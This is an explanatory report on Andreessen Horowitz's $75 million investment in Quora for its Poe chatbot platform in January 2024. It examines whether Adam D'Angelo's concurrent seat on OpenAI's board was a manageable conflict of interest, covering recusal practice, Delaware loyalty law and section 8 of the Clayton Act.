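# Andreessen Horowitz's $75 million investment in Quora for Poe, and Adam D'Angelo's seat on OpenAI's board

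## What Quora raised, from whom and for what

On 9 January 2024 Quora, an American question-and-answer website, announced that it had raised $75 million from Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z. The money was for Poe, Quora's chatbot platform, which gives people access to many companies' AI models through one interface and one subscription. Poe's users can also make chatbots, called bots, and Quora said most of the $75 million would go to the people who make them. Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, also sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the same week, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a competing catalogue of user-made chatbots.

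D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, founded Quora in 2009 with Charlie Cheever, a Facebook colleague, and has stayed on as chief executive. Quora announced Poe in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in February 2023. D'Angelo had been on OpenAI's board since 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI later set up a for-profit company, but the nonprofit's board kept control of it, including the power to dismiss its chief executive.

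The board used that power on 17 November 2023. Four of its six directors voted to remove Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were D'Angelo; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit, Sutskever publicly regretted his vote, and within five days the company announced Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. When the Poe deal came less than eight weeks later, *Quora Raises $75M From a16z*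 (2024), a report on the trade site Voicebot, described D'Angelo as the only director left from before the dismissal.

### The terms

D'Angelo said in his announcement, much of which appears in Pulse 2.0's *Quora*, that all of the new money would go to Poe because the rest of Quora already took in more cash than it spent. He expected "the majority" of the money to go to developers, which means at least $37.5 million, and he also promised faster work on Poe itself. Most of Quora's employees would keep working on the question-and-answer site.

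Andreessen Horowitz received shares in Quora and a seat on its board, which David George, a general partner at the firm, took. In the firm's account of the deal, *Investing in Quora and Poe*, George (2024) called it "Poe's latest round of funding". This is slightly misleading because Poe was a product of Quora, and the valuation the press reported was for all of Quora, including its website.

That valuation was $500 million. The share of the company that $75 million bought depends on whether this figure includes the new money. If it does, the stake is 75/500, or 15%. If it doesn't, the company was worth $575 million after the investment and the stake is 75/575, or about 13%. Analytics India Magazine's *Quora secures 75 mn from a16z to improve Poe* reported that the funding "will take Quora's valuation to $500 million", which points to 15%, though the wording of a short news item is weak evidence.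 Neither percentage reflects any special rights attached to the new shares, such as a first claim on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Investors often ask for such rights when a company's valuation has fallen.

The $500 million valuation was 72% below the $1.8 billion at which investors had valued Quora in 2017, and 75% below the $2 billion that press reports gave in May 2019. (If the $500 million excludes the new money, the comparable drops are 68% and 71%.) This made the deal a down round, a sale of shares at a lower company valuation than an earlier one. D'Angelo acknowledged the fall and attributed it to rising interest rates and a higher cost of capital over the previous two years. Those did lower the valuations of many technology companies, but they probably don't fully explain Quora's fall. Its reported revenue for 2018 was $20 million, so the 2019 valuation was a hundred times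 annual sales, and several investors had turned the company down at the time because it had made so little money.

It is not clear whether anyone invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz. D'Angelo named only that firm. George wrote that its growth fund "led" the round, as did SiliconANGLE's *Quora raises $75M, led by a16z* (2024). In venture capital that usually implies other investors took part, but neither source named any. A later company profile, Balasinorwala and Schultz's *Quora* (2025), lists Tiger Global, Founders Fund, Y Combinator and others as backers in "the round and previous rounds", so all of them could have invested only in earlier rounds. If there were smaller participants in 2024, Andreessen Horowitz itself acquired at most 15%.

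The same profile calls the deal Quora's first fundraising in nearly seven years. That fits the round that closed in April 2017, but not the 2019 reports that Quora was completing a $60 million investment led by Valor Equity Partners. The profile puts Quora's total fundraising at $301 million, which is exactly the sum of the rounds of 2010 ($11 million), 2012 ($50 million), 2014 ($80 million), 2017 ($85 million) and 2024 ($75 million), with nothing for 2019. Either the Valor investment never closed in the form the press described, or Balasinorwala and Schultz missed it, in which case the gap was under five years. The 72% drop is therefore the safer of the two figures, since it is based on a round that nobody disputes.

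### How Poe earned money and paid creators

Poe made money from subscriptions. Anyone could use it for free within limits, but the strongest models were reserved for subscribers. Around the time of the deal, according to Tech.co's *What Is Poe?*, the only paid plan cost $19.99 a month or about $200 a year. It gave users access to the newest versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and raised their daily message limit.

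Quora's costs grew with every message sent on Poe. In VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI*, an October 2023 interview, D'Angelo said Quora had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and paid them for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. A subscriber who sent many messages to an expensive model might cost Quora more than the subscription brought in, so Poe set daily limits even for paying users.

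Users could build two kinds of bot on Poe. Poe's guide for creators describes a prompt bot as a set of plain-language instructions for an existing model. Someone might tell Claude to act as a patient chemistry tutor, then name the bot and publish it. A server bot runs on the creator's own code, which receives each message and returns a reply, so a developer could use it to offer a model that Poe did not otherwise carry. Poe paid the whole cost of the underlying model for prompt bots. A server bot could also call any other bot on Poe for free.

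Free hosting gave people little reason to put serious work into a bot, and developers who ran their own models still had costs to cover. In a post quoted in *Poe Starts Sharing Revenue With Generative AI Chatbot Developers*, D'Angelo argued that many popular AI demonstrations shut down because their makers could not afford to run them. He also told VentureBeat that Quora could not negotiate a separate contract with each of thousands of small providers, so it needed a standard rate of pay that anyone could accept.

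The creator monetization program, which Quora launched on 25 October 2023, set that standard rate. It began with a commission on new subscriptions. If a student found the chemistry tutor and bought a paid plan to keep using it, Poe would credit the subscription to the tutor's creator and pass on a share of the revenue. PYMNTS reported that only US residents could take part at first, with other countries to follow. Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI* puts the maximum commission at $20 for each new subscriber, as do Balasinorwala and Schultz.

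A commission of this sort pays creators for bringing in customers, but not for use of their bots by people who have already subscribed. Quora had said in October 2023 that creators would later be able to charge for each message. Some coverage of the January deal described this as already running, but it started only on 8 April 2024. Creators set a price in points, the unit in which Poe rationed use of its models. Each message to the bot used up some of the user's points, and the creator received their value in dollars at the end of the pay period. *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization* (2024) reports that Poe advised creators to start with a price that just covered their costs and raise it if demand held up. This scheme too was at first open only to creators in the United States.

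At the maximum commission of $20, half of the fund, $37.5 million, would pay for commissions on 1,875,000 new subscriptions. That is a very large number for Poe, which Balasinorwala and Schultz put at just over one million monthly active users in October 2023, most of whom were presumably not paying. The scheme also largely financed itself, since $20 is roughly what a monthly subscriber pays in the first month. Quora gave up that first payment, bore the model costs for the month and kept whatever the customer paid later.

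Commissions alone were therefore unlikely to use up $37.5 million, but payments per message could. In the April announcement, D'Angelo wrote that Poe was on course to spend "tens of millions of dollars this year on payments" across all types of bots. At $20 million a year, the lowest amount that phrase allows, half the fund would last a little under two years. However, "all types of bots" might include official ones such as GPT-4, in which case part of the money was going to OpenAI and its peers rather than to independent creators. Balasinorwala and Schultz take the phrase to mean creators only.

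Poe's prices and rates both changed afterwards. By May 2025 its plans ran from $5 to $250 a month, with more points at each step. Plisio's *Poe AI Review* (2026), a post on a payment company's blog and not a strong source, states that creators in 23 countries could by then earn all of a new subscriber's first monthly payment or half of a first annual one, with a minimum payout of $10. Half of a $200 annual plan would be $100, five times the old $20 ceiling, so the earlier figure should be read as applying to the period around the deal.

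The subscription, the commission and the plan for per-message prices all existed before the January 2024 investment. The deal added cash to pay creators on a larger scale, and an outside investor with a board seat and an interest in Poe's growth.

### Why Andreessen Horowitz invested

George argued that the ordinary consumer had tried ChatGPT, and perhaps an AI feature in a familiar app, but found the rest of the field daunting. New models were appearing every week, each with its own website or app. He wrote that "there won't be one model to rule them all" and that people would need different models for different jobs. If so, a service that put them all in one place would be worth having, and Poe charged about as much for all of them as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's paid version alone.

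D'Angelo had been making a similar argument by comparing Poe to the early web browser, which gave developers a common way to reach the public and so made it far cheaper to put something online. He told VentureBeat that websites still competed, but on the experience they offered and no longer on the underlying technology.

Poe's business depended heavily on the prediction about models. If one company's model had become the best at nearly everything, most customers would have had little reason to pay an intermediary for the others, and Poe would have been reselling a product that its maker also sold directly. Poe needed enough people to want to switch between models, even if the models were not equally good, and it needed the makers to keep supplying a service that competed with them for subscribers.

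The second half of George's argument concerned the bots, and here his model was Roblox, an online platform where users build games for other users to play. Roblox supplies the tools, the audience and the moderation, along with a way for creators to earn a living. More games attract more players, and more players attract more people who want to build games. George thought that Poe could set off the same cycle, and said that it already showed signs of "increasing returns to scale". His evidence was that creators had made more than a million bots and that Poe was among the five largest generative AI properties, though he did not say by what measure. He also counted on Quora's own audience of more than 400 million as a source of new users. (SiliconANGLE attributed those 400 million visitors to Poe itself. In D'Angelo's announcement they are plainly visitors to the question-and-answer site, and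 Poe's users number only "millions".)

The comparison with Roblox is weaker than George made it sound. A Roblox game is built with Roblox's own tools and takes real work to rebuild elsewhere, whereas a prompt bot may be a page of instructions that its creator can paste into a rival service in a few minutes. The number of bots is therefore a poor measure of how many creators were committed to Poe. Roblox also owns its game engine, while Poe's bots mostly ran on other companies' models, so growth brought higher bills from those companies along with more revenue. Creators did benefit from using Poe, which paid those bills for them and stressed in its guide that they could move a bot from one company's model to another's as better ones came out. The GPT Store could not offer that choice because every bot there ran on OpenAI's models.

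Andreessen Horowitz had invested in some of the model makers, so it did not need Poe to defeat them. Press reports in 2023 named the firm among the buyers of OpenAI shares. In December 2023 it led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer whose models were on Poe's list. It had also invested in Character.AI, where people create chatbot characters and talk to them, and which was probably the closest of the three to Poe's own bots. These holdings fit George's view that many models would survive, and they protected the firm if he was wrong. They also gave the firm, like D'Angelo, a tie to both Quora and OpenAI. However, a minority shareholder may ordinarily own stakes in two rivals and owes neither of them loyalty, while a director takes on a duty to the organisation whose board he joins. D'Angelo already had such a duty to both Quora and OpenAI, and George took one on only to Quora.

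## The case that D'Angelo should not have held both roles

A director has a conflict of interest when his other interests could bias his judgement, whether or not they do. The case against D'Angelo can therefore be made without proof that he ever favoured Quora as an OpenAI director. It depends on whether Poe and OpenAI competed for the same customers and creators, and whether he could have kept his two roles separate by sitting out a few votes.

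### How closely the products overlapped

In the week of the deal, with the GPT Store just open, the two services compared as follows.

| | Poe | ChatGPT and the GPT Store |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $19.99 a month, with limited free use | $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, the cheapest plan that included GPTs |
| Making a bot without code | Written instructions for an existing model | Written instructions, plus extra documents and skills such as web search |
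| Connecting other software | Server bots, which run on the creator's code | "Actions", which link a GPT to an outside service |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and others | OpenAI only |
| Finding bots | Discovery tools inside the app | Searchable store with categories and a leaderboard |
| Bots made so far | More than 1 million | More than 3 million |
| Paying creators | Up to $20 per new subscriber, in the US | Promised for the first quarter of 2024, in the US |

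Poe had been a partial substitute for a ChatGPT subscription since its first months. In early 2023, Nieman Lab recommended it partly as a way to use ChatGPT without interruption. OpenAI's site was often at capacity then, and OpenAI was charging $20 a month for easier access.

User-made bots brought the products closer still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) stressed that "no coding is required", which was also the appeal of Poe's prompt bots. When D'Angelo wanted an example of what people might build on Poe, in a 2023 interview with Semafor, he chose a tutor for a language or any other subject. The first GPTs featured in OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* included a coding tutor from Khan Academy and a maths and science tutor from CK-12. (The 3 million GPTs include many that their makers never shared, so the totals are a poor guide to which catalogue was larger.)

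D'Angelo seems to have expected this. He told Semafor that AI laboratories often lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product, but that OpenAI would eventually gain this ability.

Poe also carried other companies' models, which gave D'Angelo a second conflict. If a ChatGPT Plus subscriber switched to Poe and talked only to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI lost $20 a month. If that person kept using GPT-4 through Poe, Quora paid OpenAI for the messages and had reason to want a lower price. OpenAI was therefore both Quora's rival and its supplier. Listed companies in the United States must disclose significant transactions with a director's other firm, but not that the firm competes with them, according to Meyer's *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (2023). These rules did not apply to OpenAI because it was not listed.

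### From October 2023 to January 2024

D'Angelo announced Poe's creator payments on 25 October 2023, in a blog post that PYMNTS quotes. Twelve days later, on 6 November, OpenAI announced GPTs at its developer conference. It said the GPT Store would open "later this month" and that in the coming months people would earn money based on how many others used their GPTs. HubSpot recalls that, at the conference, OpenAI specifically promised a percentage of subscription revenue for the most popular GPTs and bonuses for some categories. On 17 November, D'Angelo and three other directors removed Altman.

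The store did not open in November. In December OpenAI emailed people who had signed up to build GPTs to say it would not open that month either, because "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy". Quartz, which reported the email, suggested the fight over Altman was one of them.

Quora's deal came next, on 9 January 2024, the date on George's announcement for Andreessen Horowitz. The GPT Store opened the following day. OpenAI's launch notice puts the opening two months after the announcement of GPTs, which fits the date HubSpot gives, Wednesday 10 January. (Analytics India Magazine later gave 12 March, which must be a mistake.)

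OpenAI's store opened without payments to creators. OpenAI promised a "builder revenue program" in the first quarter, which would start with US builders and pay them based on "user engagement", and said it would provide the criteria later. In March it began testing payments with a small group of US builders, according to Analytics India Magazine. Poe had been running its own payment scheme for eleven weeks when the Quora deal was announced, so Quora was raising money to expand payments to creators when OpenAI had only promised them.

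These dates show that the companies were competing for creators and that the competition became direct while D'Angelo was on OpenAI's board, but not that he used inside knowledge. Poe had let outsiders make bots since April 2023, as VentureBeat reported, and paying them was an obvious next step that Quora could have taken without a tip from OpenAI. The delay to the GPT Store prolonged Poe's lead, but that is not evidence that D'Angelo sought this benefit for Quora.

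The deal's timing is also awkward. Funding rounds usually take weeks to negotiate, so D'Angelo was probably raising money for Poe while he was one of only three people on OpenAI's board.

### What the investment added

The conflict existed before Quora raised the $75 million, and the deal can only have deepened it. Most directly, it gave Poe far more money to spend on creators whom OpenAI also wanted. Someone who had written the instructions for a good tutoring bot could publish it on both services, but would probably put more work into the one that paid better. That week, the Ben's Bites newsletter article *Quora raises new funding for its AI chatbot platform Poe* compared the two payment schemes and likened the contest to the browser wars.

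D'Angelo pitched Poe to creators himself in D'Angelo and George's *Bringing AI to the Masses* (2024), a conversation that Andreessen Horowitz published on 20 March. He said that "almost no other platforms" shared revenue as Poe did, and that developers with expensive models to run would do best there. OpenAI had promised its own payments to creators for that same quarter. He also said that Poe was spending millions of dollars on inference, mostly with the large model providers, and that he wanted as much of it as possible to go to independent creators instead. This was a reasonable goal for Quora's chief executive, but OpenAI was one of those providers, so one of its directors was publicly hoping to send it less business.

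The deal also changed who could hold D'Angelo to account at Quora. According to The Information, for years he had kept only one other voting member on Quora's board, Matt Cohler of the venture firm Benchmark, a friend and investor. Suppose D'Angelo had learned at OpenAI of a planned product and decided that Quora should hold off on something similar to avoid exploiting what he knew. Before the deal, few people at Quora could have objected. Afterwards George, whose firm had just invested $75 million because of Poe, could ask why Poe was not progressing, and D'Angelo could not have answered honestly without breaking OpenAI's confidence.

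Finally, the deal tied Quora's share price more closely to Poe. After the down round, any recovery would have to come largely from Poe's growth. The size of D'Angelo's stake is not public, but founders who stay on as chief executive usually have a substantial one. OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity in it. If a decision by OpenAI's board helped one company at the other's expense, D'Angelo therefore stood to gain financially only if it helped Quora. This was also true before January 2024, but Quora had not yet raised money specifically to grow Poe.

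### Why recusal might not have been enough

The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, in which a director withdraws from any discussion or vote that touches his other interests. Douglas Chia, a governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that the director normally discloses the conflict and the board decides what to do about it. In most cases, Chia said, the board lets him stay if he leaves the room when the subject comes up. He added that some people think this is inadequate because the director still knows too much about both companies.

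That objection is hard to answer in a case like D'Angelo's. A director who learns in September that a product will launch in November can abstain from every vote on it, but he will still know about the launch when he decides in October what his own company should build. He may not be able to tell whether that knowledge influenced him. D'Angelo told Semafor that one reason he was excited to join OpenAI's board in 2018 was that it "would let me keep tabs on the world of AI". Quora had no chatbot then, and following a field is not the same as taking secrets from it. Still, he valued the seat partly for what he would learn there, and what he learned became more useful to Quora once it had Poe.

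Recusal also works badly when the conflict covers most of what the board discusses. Nell Minow, vice chair of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, told Meyer that missing "particular briefings or votes" was unlikely to solve such conflicts, because AI bears on every part of a company's operations and strategy. She thought each director had to decide which enterprise came first and give the other seat to someone independent. Charles Elson, the founding director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said, "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit." He thought the case for leaving one of the two grew stronger as the potential for competition increased.

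Minow and Elson were answering Meyer's questions about Reid Hoffman at Microsoft, Marc Andreessen at Meta and John Doerr at Alphabet, all of whom had ties to startups that competed with those companies. Neither expert passes judgement on D'Angelo. Meyer's article mentions him and Poe separately, along with Altman's defence of how D'Angelo had handled the conflict.

Minow's reasoning seems to apply at least as well to OpenAI. A conflicted director at Microsoft, Meta or Alphabet could still be useful on the company's large businesses outside AI, but OpenAI's board had little besides AI to discuss. OpenAI's model prices directly affected Quora's costs. Its release dates affected what Poe could sell, as did any decision to give ChatGPT's users a new model before outside developers got it. Recusing himself from all of these discussions would have kept D'Angelo from much of a director's work, but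 taking part meant helping to set the terms on which his own company competed. Elson warned of trouble with shareholders, so his argument applies less directly to OpenAI's board, which answered to a nonprofit's mission, but directors of nonprofits also owe a duty of loyalty.

Recusing D'Angelo would also have been difficult in the months around the deal, when the board had only three directors. Governance experts quoted in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) thought three were too few for proper debate, and without D'Angelo there would have been two. One of those was Taylor, the chair, who was setting up Sierra, a startup that makes chatbots for businesses and buys models from OpenAI. He told Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, that he would step aside "whenever there is a potential for overlap". A decision about what OpenAI charged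 its business customers could have disqualified both D'Angelo and Taylor, leaving Summers to make it alone. The difficulty eased in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board and three new directors arrived.

### Hoffman's departure from the same board

OpenAI had already lost a director over a similar conflict. Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, announced in March 2023 that he was leaving its board. Greylock was backing companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, such as the presentation generator Tome, and Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on technology similar to OpenAI's. In his post, which NECN quotes, he worried that his seat might appear to give some companies an economic advantage. He wrote that leaving would "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues", though he added that OpenAI had avoided conflicts so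 far, as Malay Mail (2023) also reported.

Hoffman may not have chosen to leave. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. D'Angelo kept his seat, although Poe was already open to the public and, if those people were right, OpenAI's chief executive was treating a tie to a rival as a reason to leave the board.

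Was his conflict really comparable? As a business, Inflection was arguably the more serious rival, since it trained its own models, while Poe bought many of its models from OpenAI. But D'Angelo was much more involved in Poe than Hoffman was in Inflection. Semafor's article argued that Hoffman should have been allowed to stay, because he did not run Inflection day to day and its failure would have had no material effect on his wealth or reputation, which left him little motive to leak secrets or do OpenAI harm. Neither point helps D'Angelo. He ran Quora and was making Poe the centre of its future. (As an early Facebook executive he was presumably wealthy already, so the money may have mattered less to him than the company.)

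Timing probably best explains the different treatment. In March 2023 OpenAI had no GPTs and had not announced plans for a store, so Poe could pass for a customer with a convenient app. It no longer could after 6 November, when OpenAI announced both.

Besides Hoffman, two other directors had left OpenAI's board with a conflict of interest given as the reason. Loeber recounts in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay from the day after Altman's removal, that Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, resigned in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI said Elon Musk left in 2018 because of a potential conflict with Tesla's AI work, though journalists later reported that he had tried and failed to take over the organisation. Even if the stated reasons were sometimes not the real ones, OpenAI had repeatedly accepted that a director with a competing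 interest should leave. Unlike D'Angelo, none of the three was the chief executive of a company running a competing chatbot service.

### Criticism before and after the deal

Most of the criticism of D'Angelo's two roles dates from the November 2023 crisis. Loeber called D'Angelo's conflict "more direct" than Hoffman's and thought he should have resigned when he began work on Poe, but said he was not accusing any director of having acted on a conflict. Many people on X blamed D'Angelo's conflict for the whole affair, a view that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, remembers as "wildly popular". A Bloomberg profile, summarised in Ben's Bites' *A profile of Adam D'Angelo*, noted that D'Angelo would keep his seat despite running a company that competed with ChatGPT. The experts MacLellan quoted later that month criticised the new board's size, lack of diversity and gaps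 in expertise, but did not mention Poe.

Little published criticism cites the $75 million. George's announcement praised D'Angelo's knowledge of AI but didn't mention his seat on OpenAI's board, and neither did Ben's Bites when it compared Poe with the GPT Store. Robison questioned Taylor about Sierra a month after the deal, and her article mentioned Hoffman's resignation but not D'Angelo or Quora. By June 2024, the seat was being used as a selling point. Lightspeed's *Highlights from #GenSF featuring Adam D’Angelo* (2024), a venture firm's write-up of an event about Poe, credited him with "a unique perspective" as a director of OpenAI and the software company Asana.

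The criticism continued in academic work. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, put D'Angelo and Poe first in their list of conflicts on OpenAI's board. They base this on a December 2023 newspaper article rather than on the investment, and also cite a later interview in which D'Angelo described Poe as more of a collaborator with ChatGPT than a competitor. They point out that OpenAI's three directors after the crisis counted as independent only because none of them worked for OpenAI, a test that does not cover what else a director runs.

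## The case that the conflict could be managed

D'Angelo's most important defender was Sam Altman, whom he had voted to dismiss as OpenAI's chief executive. Altman formally returned to the job on 29 November 2023, twelve days after the vote, and wrote on X that day that D'Angelo had "always been very clear" about the potential conflict, had recused himself "when appropriate" and had offered to leave the board if it ever thought that necessary (Altman, 2023). Altman added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that having a customer on the board had helped.

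Altman had a motive to write the opposite. Many people on X were already blaming the dismissal on Poe, and he could have discredited the vote against him by agreeing with them. People also told Semafor that he had pushed Hoffman out, which, if true, suggests he took such conflicts seriously. But he had good reason to make peace, because he was about to answer to a three-member board that included D'Angelo. In the same thread he wrote of "real misunderstandings" with the board and thanked Toner and McCauley, who had also voted against him.

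Altman's statement also gave no dates and named no decision from which D'Angelo had withdrawn, so "when appropriate" could mean one meeting or a dozen. Altman could vouch for what D'Angelo did in OpenAI's boardroom, but not for how D'Angelo used what he learned there when he was back at Quora. D'Angelo's offer to resign was to his credit, though it left the decision to his colleagues.

### Poe as OpenAI's customer and distributor

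Quora was an OpenAI customer before Poe existed. According to Forbes' *Inside Quora’s Quest for Relevance* (2024), it first used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write answers for its website. The answers were worse than human ones but instant, which suited a private chat better than a public forum. In Semafor's interview *Quora CEO Adam D’Angelo on Poe becoming the web browser for AI*, D'Angelo said in April 2023 that work on Poe began in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On this account, Quora was already preparing to enter the chatbot market when OpenAI, until then mainly a supplier of models, moved into it, so D'Angelo did not set out to copy an OpenAI product. As a director, however, he might have had some idea of what was coming.

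D'Angelo told Semafor that Poe was like a games console. Game makers want their games on every console, and he thought AI laboratories should likewise want their models on Poe, where they could reach more people. He still held this view in the interview that Fan and Nguyen cite, which took place after OpenAI had opened its own store.

Whether he was right depends on what Poe's subscribers would have done without it. Suppose Quora paid OpenAI an average of $5 a month per subscriber. Since ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, Poe would have raised OpenAI's revenue only if fewer than a quarter of those subscribers would otherwise have bought Plus. Neither the actual payment nor that share is public, and the calculation leaves out the cost of running the models and Poe's free users, whose messages also earned OpenAI money. Poe quite possibly brought OpenAI more revenue than it took away, at least at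 first. The argument became weaker in November 2023, when OpenAI started asking creators to build on its own platform. A creator who chose Poe instead might still send OpenAI some revenue, but would not add to the GPT Store.

The supply contract softened the rivalry, but it also put D'Angelo on both sides of a negotiation. This second conflict is much easier to manage. D'Angelo could leave the contract decision to others, and OpenAI's staff could compare Quora's price with what similar customers paid. If Quora simply paid the published rates, there was very little to decide. Competition between the two products is harder to manage because it isn't confined to a particular decision from which he could recuse himself.

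Altman's remark about customer representation is harder to accept as a defence. A large customer can tell a board what is wrong with the product, but companies usually get this advice from customer councils and account managers, without giving the customer a vote or access to unreleased plans.

D'Angelo also had a defence that a director of an ordinary company would not have. OpenAI's board answered to a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure advanced AI benefited humanity. He told Semafor that he was speaking for Quora and not OpenAI, and that his role on the board was to help keep such systems aligned with human values. If the directors spent their time on that and left prices and launches to management, he had less confidential information to misuse and fewer votes to recuse himself from than critics assumed. Poe, which offered the public models from several companies, also did not obviously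 harm the mission.

D'Angelo's views on safety and his business interests favored the same outcome, which made the conflict harder to manage. He told Semafor that he did not expect one company to win, and that a dangerous AI system would face equally powerful systems in other people's hands. He thought many competing models would make the world safer, and Poe could not survive without them. He may have held both beliefs for good reasons. But if the board had to decide how widely to share a new model, neither he nor anyone else could easily have separated his views on safety from his business interests.

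### What boards usually do

According to Altman, D'Angelo had disclosed his conflict and sat out the discussions it affected, which is the usual procedure, as Chia outlined it to Meyer. His standing offer to resign went slightly further than that procedure requires.

David Berger, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Meyer that companies often invite such directors because they know the industry so well. The company has to weigh the risk against the loss of that knowledge, and judge whether it trusts the director not to misuse what he learns on the board. D'Angelo had relevant experience. He had run a large consumer internet company for more than a decade, and in 2023 OpenAI was changing from a laboratory into one. After the crisis, he was also the only director who could tell the new board what the old one had known. Altman's statement is a very strong character reference for him.

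Berger also argued that Silicon Valley gains from the spread of knowledge between companies, and pointed to California's rules against noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival. The analogy is weak because an engineer who moves to a competitor no longer hears the old employer's plans, whereas D'Angelo kept receiving OpenAI's while he ran Quora. Berger acknowledged that these connections could encourage monopolies and cut wealthy insiders off from the rest of the world.

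Chia doubted that directors were held accountable even at listed companies, where shareholders very rarely vote one out. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders and its board chose its own members, so D'Angelo's fellow directors, and in extreme cases regulators or the courts, had to judge whether the conflict was manageable.

### The duty of loyalty

A director's duty of loyalty requires him to put the organisation's interests ahead of his own when he acts for it. He may not use its confidential information for himself or take a business opportunity that belongs to it. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law did not forbid conflicts of interest in themselves. Under section 144 of its corporation law, as it then stood, a contract with a director's other company was not void solely because of his interest if the disinterested directors knew the facts and approved it in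 good faith, or if it was fair to the corporation. This rule fairly clearly covers Quora's purchases from OpenAI.

Delaware's courts have even cleared a director who ran a competitor. Peter Broz owned and managed a mobile phone company while he sat on the board of a rival, Cellular Information Systems, and in the 1990s he bought an operating licence for his own company. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that he had not breached his duty. Cellular Information Systems had known about his other business throughout, and it neither wanted the licence nor could afford it. The first fact helps D'Angelo, provided Altman was right about D'Angelo's disclosures, but the second does not, because OpenAI very much wanted to sell chatbots. The case establishes that running a competitor is not automatically disloyal, and that much depends on what the director told the board.

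### Section 8 of the Clayton Act

Federal antitrust law is stricter. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two corporations at once if they compete so closely that an agreement to stop competing would break the antitrust laws. This rule against interlocking directorates is meant to remove the temptation to collude or share secrets. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, cites court rulings that an interlock is unlawful even without proof that it harmed competition. Recusal is therefore no defence, and if section 8 had applied to D'Angelo, he would have had to give up one of the posts however scrupulously he behaved.

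Meyer wrote that section 8 covers only publicly traded corporations, which would exclude OpenAI and Quora. This seems to be a mistake, because the statute refers to "any two corporations" and exempts banks and trust companies but not unlisted firms. Musk's complaint concerned Hoffman, who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft until March 2023, and a Microsoft executive who later attended OpenAI's board meetings without a vote. The agencies took no position on those facts, but they did not treat OpenAI's private ownership as an obstacle. They also cited the removal of two directors whom Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had placed on the board of Epic Games, which is privately held. Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* (2025) described the filing as a warning to both public and private companies. Meyer may have been thinking of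 the securities rules on disclosing directors' transactions, which do depend on whether a company is listed.

OpenAI's structure raises a better objection. The statute has no exemption for nonprofits, and Miller's *Interlocking Directories and the Antitrust Laws*, a lawyers' newsletter article, gives the example of a doctor who risks breaking it when nominated to the boards of two nonprofit hospitals. But OpenAI's nonprofit sold ChatGPT subscriptions through a limited liability company it controlled, and lawyers disagree about whether the statute's term "corporations" includes such companies. Milbank's *Behind the Section 8 Ball* (2023) observed that the agencies appeared to think it does, contrary to their own earlier practice and some court rulings. That year the FTC had brought what Davis Polk, in *FTC challenges director interlock involving non-corporate entity*, believed was the first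 case of its kind. OpenAI would probably have been exempt if a court counted only the nonprofit's own sales, but it would easily have been large enough if the court looked at the whole group, as the agencies' warnings against putting form over substance suggest it should.

Quora's size is less certain. On the day of the deal, section 8 applied only if each corporation had capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, its net worth) above $45,257,000. It exempted the two companies if either one's competing sales were below $4,525,700 or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales were below 4% of its total. McDermott's *FTC Increases 2024 Thresholds for HSR Filings and Interlocking Directorates* lists both these dollar thresholds and their replacements, $48,559,000 and $4,855,900. The new thresholds took effect on 22 January, thirteen days after the deal (FTC, 2024).

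All of these tests are based on the last completed financial year. Assuming both companies used calendar years, the relevant year throughout 2023 was 2022, when Poe was not yet open to the public and ChatGPT had no paid plan. D'Angelo was therefore almost certainly not in breach of section 8 when he voted to remove Altman, even though the two products were competing directly by then.

From January 2024, the sales threshold applied to 2023 sales. Poe would have needed about 22,600 annual subscriptions at $200 to reach it. That is a little over 2% of its roughly one million monthly users, so its sales could have been above or below the threshold. Even if they were above it, the statute lets a director who was eligible when elected stay for a year after a change in either company's affairs makes him ineligible. D'Angelo could have stayed until about the end of 2024, though re-election to OpenAI's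 board in the meantime would have ended this grace period early.

The $75 million investment would first have counted towards Quora's net worth at the end of 2024. It was well above the section 8 threshold by itself, so Quora could no longer have been exempt because of its size unless large past losses had offset the investment. From 2025, with D'Angelo still in both posts, section 8 was a real possibility if Poe's sales were high enough and a court was willing to look past OpenAI's legal structure.

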